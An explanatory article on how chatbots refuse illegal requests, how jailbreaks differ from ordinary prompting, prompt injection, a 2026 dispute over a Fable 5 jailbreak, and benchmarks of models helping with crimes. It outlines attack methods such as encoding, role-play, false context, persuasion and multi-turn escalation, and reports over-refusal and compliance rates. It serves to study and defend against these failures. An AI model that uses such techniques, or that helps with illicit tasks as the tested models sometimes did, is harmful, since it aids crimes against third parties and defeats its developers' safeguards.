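# Steering Chatbots into Illegal Tasks: Ordinary Prompting, Hidden Jailbreaks and the Evidence on Safeguards

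## How chatbots decide what to refuse

A chatbot is a program that answers requests written in everyday language. The best known (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok) run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Some of that text concerns crime, including court reports, thrillers, chemistry books and security manuals. A model can therefore often help with fraud as fluently as with a tax return, so the companies add safeguards, meaning anything that stops a chatbot from giving harmful help. A refusal is a response that declines the request.

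No current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. People often make the stronger claim that anyone who finds the right words can get a chatbot to help with something illegal. How far that is true depends on what happens between the request and the reply.

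### From request to reply

Software splits a user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so a chatbot can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

After its first round of training, a model will continue more or less any text, including a request for a forged prescription. Developers then train it further on conversations. Usually, people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, and a second program learns to score replies as those people would. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal to a working answer, the model becomes more likely to refuse requests of that kind.

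Companies also train chatbots on written guidelines. Anthropic has a long document called *Claude's Constitution*, which it says directly shapes how the model behaves. Anthropic generally favours teaching judgment over fixed rules, because rules can't cover every situation. It keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on significant help with a biological weapons attack, for cases where an error would be too harmful or where flexibility would make the model easier to manipulate. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, publicly describes how its models should behave. The first version (OpenAI, 2024) similarly set rules for high-stakes cases and adjustable defaults for most others.

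This training changes which replies are likely but leaves most of the model's underlying knowledge in place. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models do not yet fully follow the company's own rules. Training cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that had learned to refuse when it saw certain alarming words would offer little protection against a user who left those words out. OpenAI treats the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published alongside that post, presents tests of how well the models follow the Spec.

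Refusal has also become less all-or-nothing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company changed the refusal style in its Spec to "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. In one of the Spec's examples, the model declines to give instructions for a weapon and then describes general engineering steps from harmless fields. Some replies go further and give part of the harmful help while withholding the details needed to use it. This is partial compliance, and anyone counting failures has to decide how to classify it.

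A chatbot's model usually receives more than the user's message. A business that builds a product on someone else's model (an "operator" in Anthropic's terms) usually supplies a system prompt, which gives standing instructions, often invisible to the user, on what the chatbot is for and what it should avoid. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by source. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's own system-level instructions come next, followed by the developer's, the user's, and finally guidelines that context can override even without an explicit instruction. A user can therefore set aside the default against abuse by asking for a comic insult, but can't override the root rule against helping with a bomb. All these instructions reach the model as text, so the ranking works only to the extent that training has taught the model to follow it.

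Many companies add classifiers, which are separate models that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier can stop a request before the chatbot answers, or catch an answer that refusal training failed to prevent. Classifiers that check the finished answer can catch dangerous replies to innocent-sounding questions, which those that check only the request may miss. Testing by expert attackers is the best way to measure how much protection classifiers add.

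The last layer of safeguards acts on the user's account, and it may act only after the chatbot has answered. According to GAO, commercial developers say they monitor how people use their models after release, and one reported blocking users who break its policies. Monitoring can also expose a fault in the model itself. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. Monitoring is less helpful when a single conversation is dangerous, because the response may come too late. When GAO covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026, one company suspended a tester's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, but the testers had already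 read the material and could not tell whether the removals were safeguards or errors. A late suspension can still block further requests and may give investigators a lead.

Some misuse has to be caught mainly at the account level. OpenAI's usage policies forbid spam and scams, yet a scammer's polite email about an unpaid invoice may look exactly like a genuine one. OpenAI accepts that the model has trouble catching such violations, because they depend on what the user does with the text afterwards.

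### Why wording can change the answer

A chatbot usually has to judge a request from the conversation alone, and the user wrote most of it. OpenAI concedes that its models rarely have full information about the user's situation, the user's intent or how the answer will later be used. GAO says misuse is possible because generative AI cannot easily distinguish a harmless request from a malicious one.

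The model therefore has to infer intent from wording. Under OpenAI's Spec, it should assume good intentions and comply when a request is ambiguous and no other rule forbids helping. It should not ask what the user intends in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would achieve little, since a person planning a crime can give an acceptable answer.

OpenAI's standard example is shoplifting. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with it, but if a user claims to run a small shop and asks what methods to look out for, the model should list common ones without detailed instructions. Some of the information is the same in both cases. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could use the shopkeeper's answer, but it treats this as human misuse and may act against the user's account. The example was already in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024.

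Another pair of examples differs almost only in the user's intent. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius, the model should apply the school formula, because a mention of a bomb is not a reason to refuse. If the user says they need the same number to buy enough explosive, the model should refuse and should not supply the formula either. The formula is harmless, but OpenAI's stated reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose. Such refusals withhold cooperation more than knowledge, and a user can avoid them by not stating the purpose.

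Other rules apply regardless of context. The Spec forbids detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities, including a precise recipe for an illegal drug, even if the user gives a historical or educational purpose. The ban also covers forbidden text that is disguised, for example by writing it backwards or in cipher. These examples come from the October 2025 version. The release notes list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenage users, but no change to the rule on illicit behaviour.

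If a false story gets a chatbot to give general advice on preventing theft, the chatbot is still following its developer's policy, but if the same story gets it to give a drug recipe, the safeguard has failed. A test that counts both as "successful" requests will make the safeguards look weaker than they are, at least when measured against that policy.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's rules, considers a user who claims to be a nurse. It argues that people will find and share any phrase that unlocks the answer, so a chatbot should trust the claim only if it comes with signals that are hard to fake. A long chat history consistent with nursing might be enough, but a bare statement in the first message would not. More generally, the commentary argues that a rule for trusting users has to work even when users know the rule. That standard is hard to meet,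 and a model that met it by distrusting everyone would turn away many real nurses.

Some companies instead vet users outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two tiers of access for approved computer-security defenders, who may use the models in explicitly authorised engagements. This vetting suits a small professional group with credentials, but would be hard to extend to every novelist or worried parent with an awkward question.

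### Three meanings of "illegal task"

Reports about chatbots and crime use "illegal task" to mean different things, most often information that could help someone commit a crime, such as how to get past a lock or avoid detection. The harm in any one answer is hard to judge because the user still has to carry out the crime and may fail. The information may also have lawful uses or be available in a library.

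A chatbot can also produce text that is itself unlawful, or that becomes unlawful once someone sends or publishes it. Sexual material involving children is the clearest case, and the only content that OpenAI bans even when the user supplies the original and asks just for a translation. Threats, forged documents and housing advertisements that exclude people by race can also be unlawful, depending on the country. The user has little or nothing left to do once the chatbot has written such text, and even a partial answer may do the harm.

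Agents are models that can act through tools such as a browser or a payment system, so an agent might commit the unlawful act itself. GAO gives the example of a combination of AI systems that both writes and delivers phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI also distinguishes between providing information and acting. It allows models to transform sensitive text that a user has provided, but a model may not carry out a prohibited action on the ground that it is only "translating" the user's instructions. With an agent, there may be no person between the model's output and the victim, and some actions are difficult to reverse.

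A refusal rate for one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. A model that refuses to give advice on fraud might still write the fraudulent letter, or fill in the web form if the request is presented as routine office work.

### Company policy and the law

Chatbots refuse requests according to company policy, which only partly overlaps with the law. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the 2024 version put its ban on facilitating illegal activity under the heading of complying with applicable laws. He argued that US law by default protects a general explanation of how to do something illegal, provided the speaker does not direct or incite the act. He could see why a company would not want to give shoplifting tips, but did not think the law was the reason. The 2025 version fits his objection better. It separates the rule on obeying applicable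 law from a higher-authority rule on refusing to facilitate illicit behaviour, and it uses the argument about endorsement to defend refusing users who state an illicit intent.

Commercial motives also influence what chatbots refuse, and the companies are fairly open about this. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its Spec. Anthropic writes that its more specific guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints or reputation.

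Because laws vary by place, it is even harder for refusals to match them closely. The Spec accepts that legal limits may depend on where the developer and the user are, but the same model answers people in places where buying cannabis is legal and in places where it is a crime. Some rules also don't deserve protection. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) observe in *Blind Refusal* that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rule is deeply unjust or absurd, or comes from an illegitimate authority. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and tightening the safeguards leads to more of it. A test that uses "illegal" requests therefore needs a stated standard, whether that is a company's policy, one country's law or the researchers' own judgment.

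### Three questions for the evidence

The claim that the right words will get a chatbot to help with illegal tasks combines three separate questions: whether it can be done, how often it works, and who can do it and with how much effort.

A single success is enough to show that a chatbot's safeguards can be bypassed, and GAO's covert tests succeeded against four major products. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators obtained usable information for a simulated attack from each product in less than 12 hours of testing. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO took the results as evidence that the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies operating them, a conclusion the tests support.

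GAO's tests cannot show how often safeguards fail. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among the platforms. To measure how often safeguards fail, researchers need many requests, chosen in advance, and a fixed standard for what counts as help. They can then report a compliance rate, the share of requests on which the model gives the help asked for. That rate applies only to the requests and standard used. The same model will have a higher rate on a list of mild questions than on a list of requests for weapons.

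Measuring the effort needed to get past a safeguard requires a record of who tried, what they already knew and how long they took. GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators used outside sources and their own expertise to fill out their plans. Up to 12 hours of work by federal investigators and a single sentence from a teenager would both count as a success, but a safeguard that only the investigators can get past still stops most of the people who might try.

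## Where ordinary prompting ends and a hidden jailbreak begins

The effort a request takes depends largely on how the user has to reword it. Some users simply ask, while others disguise a forbidden request so that the chatbot's safeguards never detect it. People use "jailbreak" for nearly everything in between, and sometimes for the plain question too, so claims about jailbreaks are hard to compare. A four-step scale helps separate these cases.

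### Four steps

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) mention that they used a harmless request, asking a chatbot to insult the user, in a preliminary experiment at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

A plain request, such as "Insult me," states what the user wants and adds nothing meant to change the answer. It takes no skill to write, and it gives no background story, true or false. The model can read it, and a person reading it would notice nothing odd.

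Persuasive framing, a skill most people learn in childhood, is a readable request with added social pressure. The user might start by praising the chatbot's wit, or ask for a gentle tease and then for something ruder. The model can still read exactly what the user wants, and the user need not have lied. A human reader might find the flattery excessive but would recognize it as flattery.

In a false-context prompt, the user makes a readable request but lies about who is asking or why. For example, the user claims to be an actor rehearsing a scene in which a stranger abuses them, when no such scene exists. A human reader probably wouldn't notice the lie, because only someone who knows the user could spot it. Making up the actor story takes no training, but a convincing story for a technical request may take some knowledge of the user's claimed trade.

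A hidden jailbreak is a prompt built so that the model or its filters do not recognise the forbidden request. The builder might disguise the request, break it up or bury it in other material, while leaving enough for the model to work out what to do. It hardly matters whether any stated context is true. A human reader would usually notice that something was strange, but might not see what. A specialist can take months to invent such a prompt, but copying one posted online may take a minute.

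| | Plain request | Persuasive framing | False context | Covert jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model read what the user wants? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well enough to answer, but at least one safeguard does not recognise it |
| Is the stated context true? | There is none | It can be | No | Hardly matters |
| Would a human reader notice anything odd? | No | At most some flattery or pressure | Not without outside facts | Usually |
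| What skill does it take? | None | Everyday social skill | A plausible story | Technical skill to invent, little to copy |

Ordinary prompting covers plain requests, everyday persuasion and any true context. An actor who really has a scene to rehearse is therefore prompting in the ordinary way, even if an impostor types the same words. As with OpenAI's shopkeeper and shoplifter, the text doesn't show which of the two wrote it, so a researcher reading the chat logs can't tell either.

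Real prompts also mix the steps. The later Wharton experiments tested persuasion, but several of their prompts placed the model in a short invented scene, and another group of prompts formatted the request as computer data. The experiments varied the social pressure and kept the rest of the prompt roughly constant, as a test of persuasion should, but some of the prompts don't resemble how most people talk to a chatbot.

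### What counts as a jailbreak

Published definitions differ on where ordinary prompting becomes a jailbreak. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published to inform other standards, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means the attack comes from the system's main user. Because this definition depends on intent, it covers the impostor but not the actor.

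MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, has a similar definition. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as "user-provided input intended to circumvent safety constraints" and so obtain restricted behaviour. Flattery would count as a jailbreak if the user meant it to get round a refusal.

Some research papers define jailbreaks without reference to intent. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack on a prompt the model has learned to refuse as an attempt to get an on-topic answer by submitting a modified version of that prompt. Under this definition, any modification counts, including a truthful one.

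In a post about the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Praise is hardly unusual. Whether a made-up job counts as unusual depends on how common such stories are, which the definition doesn't address.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead defines a jailbreak by how the prompt is constructed. In its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a jailbreak "wraps these unpermitted prompts with additional content" to trick the system into answering. That fits a false story very well but a disguised request less well, since the user may have rewritten the forbidden words without adding any. The broadest definition is *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. It also covers people who alter the model's internal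 values or disable its safety mechanisms, which an ordinary user of a public chatbot can't do.

Read literally, the definitions cover these steps:

| Definition | Plain request | Persuasive framing | False context | Covert jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | No | If meant to get round a restriction | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Goel and colleagues | No | If meant to get round a restriction | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
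| Wei and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Doubtful | Unclear | Yes |
| CNAS | No | If the added words trick the system | Yes | Mostly |
| MITRE | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with changes to the model itself |

None of them clearly includes a plain request. If a chatbot answers a plain request that its developer wanted it to refuse, the safeguard has failed, but the user has not jailbroken the chatbot.

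MLCommons builds this distinction into its test, which first measures how a system responds to 1,200 prompts across twelve risk categories under "naïve, non-adversarial user" conditions. It then attacks the same system. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* lists role-playing, misdirection and encoding among the attack techniques. The main result is the "resilience gap", the share of safe responses in the baseline test minus the share under attack. If a system responded safely to 90% of the baseline prompts and 70% of the attacks, its gap would be 20 percentage points. A system that responded safely to only 40% of prompts in both tests would have a gap of zero, so the gap has to be interpreted alongside the baseline. Because the attacks include both role-play and encoding, a single total for "jailbreaks" combines false context with covert methods.

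Even the same researchers use "jailbreak" in two ways. On their web page, Meincke and colleagues contrast persuasion with jailbreaks, which they describe as technical exploits that a malicious user does not need. They call the weakness they found "sociological, not technical". But Penn Today, the university's news site, quotes Lennart Meincke as saying that people "can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques". The two statements are compatible because "jailbreak" refers to a technique on the web page and to a result in the quotation. A reader who sees only the quotation could easily imagine hackers, when the experiment tested persuasion such as appeals to family ties.

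### Prompt injection is a different problem

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a restaurant's web page, and the page contains an instruction for any chatbot reading it to insert an insult. The chatbot then insults the user, who never asked for it. This is an example of prompt injection, which here means that text from a third party misleads the model.

Indirect prompt injection, as Vassilev and colleagues call it, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, as text. An attacker who controls a document or web page can therefore put instructions in it, sometimes where a human reader cannot see them. The person harmed is often the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user wants the forbidden output and any victim is usually someone else.

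The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" overlap in practice. NIST also uses the term "direct prompt injection", in which the user's own instructions compete with those of the company that built the application. Goel and colleagues follow a draft international standard in treating jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, whereas NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks. An older page of Anthropic's developer documentation describes both as things that users do. The two can also occur together, when a planted text contains a jailbreak. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who wrote the misleading text and whether the user wanted the result.

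### Two explanations from 2023

Definitions describe what attackers do but do not explain why a model that has learned to refuse complies anyway. Wei and colleagues offered two explanations that later researchers still use.

The researchers called the first explanation competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, GPT-4 gave harmful help after the researchers added an innocuous-looking instruction about the form of the reply. When they replaced the instruction with a neutral one, the harmful answers stopped. In another test, they reversed a set of instructions that had made refusals unlikely, and GPT-4 gave no restricted answers to any of the prompts. These controls suggest that the content of the added instruction, not merely the presence of extra text, caused the failure.

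Their other explanation is mismatched generalization, which means that a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Their main example was a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and numbers. GPT-4 could read and follow instructions encoded this way, but its safety training had probably included nothing so unnatural.

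The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 prompts from the companies' red-teaming (authorised attempts to make a system fail) and a second set of 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. Attacks built on the two explanations succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 from the red-teaming. The researchers scored only whether the answer was on topic, not whether it was accurate or useful. The models are more than three years old, so those success rates apply to an earlier generation of safeguards.

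The two explanations partly match the scale, with competing objectives at the persuasive end and mismatched generalization at the covert end. In persuasion, the model can read the request, but something else outweighs the rule. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works, but they suspect two causes. Human raters reward replies that seem polite and cooperative. Models also learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts and treat members of their own group more leniently. Imitating human writing is not quite the same as trying to help, but Wei and colleagues did count plausible continuation among the competing objectives. False context also fits this explanation. NIST lists role-play under competing objectives, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims of a research or educational purpose there.

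At the other end, text in an unfamiliar encoding is both a covert jailbreak and a clear case of mismatched generalization. But the match breaks down in several places:

- An instruction about the form of the reply can exploit competing objectives with no flattery, no false story and no disguise. A human reader would see at once that someone was trying to get round a refusal. The four-step scale has no good place for such a prompt, which takes more know-how than everyday persuasion but hides nothing.
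- NIST counts translation into a less common language as mismatched generalization. For somebody who speaks that language at home, the same text is simply a plain request.
- A long conversation can involve both failures. *Speak Out of Turn* concerns requests spread over several turns. The model's training to follow instructions across a conversation competes with its training to refuse, and safety training has included few such conversations.

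The last case, from *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), also bears on everyday persuasion. Asking for something mild and then for something worse is an old sales technique, and the Wharton experiments included a version of it. When it works on a chatbot, the model may have learned to imitate how people respond to social pressure, or its safety training may have dealt mostly with single messages, and the success alone does not show which.

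Later work has mostly refined the two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but notes that researchers still poorly understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks. It sorts failures by the domains of language that each stage of training covered, which describes more precisely what safety training does not cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* investigates the hypothesis that attack techniques that fail individually may succeed when combined, because the combination is less like anything in the model's safety training.

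NIST's vocabulary also includes automated methods for finding jailbreaks. Some use mathematical optimisation to find text that produces a chosen response, and others use one model to write attacks on a second while a third judges the results. These categories describe how people make jailbreaks more than why they work. Automation also makes a strange prompt weaker evidence of a skilled user, since someone running a finished program may need to understand very little about it.

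### Hidden from whom?

A covert prompt only partly hides a request from the model. It disguises the request to avoid triggering the behaviour the model learned in safety training, but the model must still be able to use its general abilities to work out what the user wants, or it couldn't give useful help.

A prompt can hide a request from a safety filter even when the chatbot understands it. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, or attackers will use abilities of the model that the weaker mechanism cannot follow. Even if a prompt gets past the filter, the chatbot may still refuse. A report that a prompt "bypassed the safeguards" is therefore clearer when it names the safeguard.

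"Hidden" can also mean secret from the public. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in computer security scores secrecy separately, under a measure called discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work or stays confidential with a trusted reporter can score zero. Secrecy and disguise are independent. One early jailbreak of ChatGPT was not hidden in any of these senses. It told the model in readable English to play a character without restrictions, and users shared it so widely that it acquired a name.

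### A dispute over an ordinary request

The boundary had practical consequences in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers meant to block dangerous computer-security work. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

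According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. CNAS says the administration described this as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner".

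Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* instead described the method as a potential narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Programmers make that request every day. By this account, the prompt was close to an ordinary request, and only the result made it look like a jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the incident sound minor. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration. Those comparisons help assess how dangerous the output was, but they don't settle whether the prompt was a jailbreak. That question is awkward because, by its own account, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety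 margin. A prompt that got a harmless answer to a request within this margin still got past a safeguard, and Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported so far as "minor" ones of this sort.

If a developer widens the margin, ordinary rewording can therefore become a jailbreak, because a programmer who rephrases a newly forbidden request is getting around a restriction. Anthropic tightened the safeguard by training a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

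### A difference of kind or of degree

Hidden jailbreaks arguably differ in kind from ordinary prompting because a model may answer a disguised request without ever classifying it as forbidden. In the Wharton experiments, which used undisguised persuasion, some models' written reasoning included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. A model that detects the flattery and still complies has not mistaken the request for something else.

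These problems need different repairs. For disguised requests, the developer can extend safety training to more forms of text or build filters that read them. For persuasion, the developer has to change how firmly the model keeps to a rule when something conflicts with it, and Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve this. Neither repair does much about a plausible lie, because the fact that would expose it is outside the conversation, though vetting users might help.

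MLCommons (2026) also favours sorting attacks by mechanism, with each attack in exactly one category. One practical reason is that the automated judges that score these tests can have blind spots for particular families of attack, which an overall average may hide.

The argument that ordinary prompting and hidden jailbreaks differ in degree starts from how models learn to refuse. CNAS explains that training gives a model an approximate boundary between what it answers and what it refuses, and that no amount of data makes this boundary perfect. Praise, a false job title or an odd format may push a request across it. Whether a disguise works also depends on the system and the date. A cipher that hid a request from a model in 2023 may be recognisable to its successor, in which case the same prompt would no longer count as covert.

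People who assess how dangerous a jailbreak is mostly use graded measures. Anthropic's draft scale scores discoverability, how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how much effort and skill it takes to use. CNAS proposes similar measures, including whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also while the model carries out long tasks. Neither has a separate score for whether the request was disguised.

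The claim that ordinary prompting and hidden jailbreaks differ in kind is easier to defend for clear cases of each, where the distinction helps developers identify what to repair, than for prompts that combine flattery, lies and an exploit of a gap in training. Graded measures are more useful for judging risk, because an everyday appeal that works for anybody may do more harm than a disguise that only a few specialists can build.

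## Tests that ask plainly for illegal help

The share of plain requests that a chatbot complies with is the baseline for judging every more elaborate method. Tests that send the same plain requests to each model show how readily it helps someone who uses that wording. They usually don't show whether the help would work, because the testers don't carry out the crime.

### Requests built from court records

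Many earlier tests covered a few alarming subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) started instead from Chinese and US court judgments. They borrowed the idea of complicity from criminal law, where it means taking part in a crime by helping someone else commit it, and called a chatbot's version "complicit facilitation".

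The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the facts of each case as an anonymous first-person story in everyday language. Legal experts drew up 50 purposes the narrator might have, 25 for each country. Some were practical, such as getting tools or choosing a time and place. Others concerned the narrator's state of mind, and many concerned what to do after the event, such as falsely claiming self-defence. Software paired each story with a random purpose, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the matching question.

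This produced 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence, including rice smuggling. People checked 300 requests from each country and found that over 90% described something unlawful, made sense and stayed faithful to the case. The flawed requests, up to a tenth, are too few to account for the main results.

The researchers tested ten models, two of them both with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4o scored the replies against a set of rules, such as whether the reply offered assistance or advice, and its scores agreed with human raters' more than 96% of the time. The researchers published the share of safe replies, meaning those that gave no help. Subtracting that share from 100% gives these compliance rates:

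| Model | Chinese cases | US cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 17% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-3 (8B), with reasoning | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen-3 (8B), without reasoning | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 32% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 34% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37% | 41% |
| o3-mini | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 47% |
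| Mistral-3.1 (24B) | 67% | 54% |
| Magistral (24B) | 85% | 75% |

Even the most cautious model helped with about one request in seven. These rates are high for plain requests with no attempt to get round a refusal, but the test counted any assistive information or support as compliance. A reply that combined a stern warning with a little useful advice would probably have failed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a Claude model.

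The results are also less reassuring than GPT-4's earlier score of over 90% on the illegal-activity part of SafetyBench, a test that asks models to pick out which of several actions is unlawful. A model can evidently identify an action as illegal and still help with it.

### Everyday crime gets the most help

Across the models, over half the replies to requests about harbouring offenders gave some help. The compliance rate was above 40% for drug offences, smuggling, disorderly conduct and illegal gambling. Wang and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4o in the Chinese and US cases, DeepSeek-R1 in the Chinese cases and o3-mini in the US cases. All three models helped more with non-violent crimes than with violent ones. For GPT-4o, the gap was somewhere between 8 and 18 percentage points in the Chinese cases and between 4 and 12 in the US cases.

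The Chinese judgments also recorded sentences, which the researchers used to measure how serious each crime was. The models complied less often as sentences grew longer. Most real cases carry short sentences, so the models were most likely to help with the crimes that people commit most often. Court records can't show whether these are also the crimes that people most often ask chatbots about.

The user's purpose also made a difference. Models gave more help with false excuses than with committing the crime, by 14 to 21 points for o3-mini in the US cases. Requests for excuses are an awkward test because defence lawyers routinely help accused people put their case, and the lawful defences are public knowledge. But these requests specified that the excuse was deceptive, so answering them was still a failure. It was arguably a milder failure than helping to plan a robbery, though the overall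 compliance rate counts both equally.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the unevenness comes from the training text, since news reports and encyclopaedias focus on violent and sensational crimes. They tried to fix it by training versions of Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1 on widely used safety datasets. Training on example answers made Llama less safe in both countries and Qwen less safe in the Chinese cases. Training on pairs of better and worse replies helped Qwen a little, but produced no consistent improvement. The results suggest that the public datasets omit much of ordinary crime, though they don't show much about what a large company could achieve with its own data.

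Some newer models also refuse certain kinds of request far more often than others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of refusals, tested models including GPT-5 and GPT-5.3. Together, the models declined about 95% of requests concerning violent crimes, 92% of those concerning sex-related crimes and 47% of those for specialised advice, a category that covers subjects such as medicine and law. Much of that advice is legal, so a low refusal rate may be appropriate. The figures for violent and sex-related crimes are a better guide to how the models respond to requests for help with obvious crimes.

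### Refusing more is not the same as refusing well

Llama-3.1 had the lowest compliance rate in most of the court-record tests, mainly because it refused briefly and without explanation. Only about 1% of its replies both warned the user of the consequences and suggested a lawful alternative. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both in 83% of the Chinese cases, where its compliance rate was nearly the same as Llama-3.1's. A reply that includes the warning and the alternative is more useful to someone about to break the law than a brief refusal.

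A model that refuses a lot may not be safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found practically no correlation (−0.03). Airavata refused the most harmless requests, about 41%, but still complied with about 12% of harmful ones. Several other models complied with almost no harmful requests, so very low rates are achievable on that set of prompts.

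Irrelevant details about the user can also shift a model's answer. Wang and colleagues added a short phrase to each request giving the user's age, job, race, religion or gender. In the US cases, GPT-4o and o3-mini gave more help to users described as non-white, by roughly 2 to 7 points. GPT-4o's compliance rate was 4 to 7 points higher for elderly users than for young adults in the Chinese cases, but age made no significant difference in the US cases. People without a religion and people in lower-status jobs got more help in both countries, while gender had no significant effect.

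DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning may help explain the gaps between groups. A second model rated that reasoning, with the group's name hidden, for how warm and how competent it made the group sound. Groups that came across as less warm or less competent got more illicit help. This is a correlation between group averages, and a model's written reasoning is an incomplete account of how it reached an answer. Wang and colleagues worry that criminals could claim a favoured identity to get past a refusal, but the gaps are only a few points, so this would seldom change whether the model refuses.

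### Persuading someone else to commit the crime

A chatbot can also contribute to a crime by talking another person into it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested this with the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which they developed with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The test uses three models. The model being tested is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who initially disagrees, and a third judges whether each message attempts to persuade.

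APE counts a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed, because researchers can't ethically test terrorist recruitment on real people, and a simulated person may not react as a real one would. A message that fails on one reader may also work on another. The 600 statements fall into six groups of 100, ranging from harmless facts and opinions, through conspiracy theories, to acts that almost everyone considers wrong. The last group covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture.

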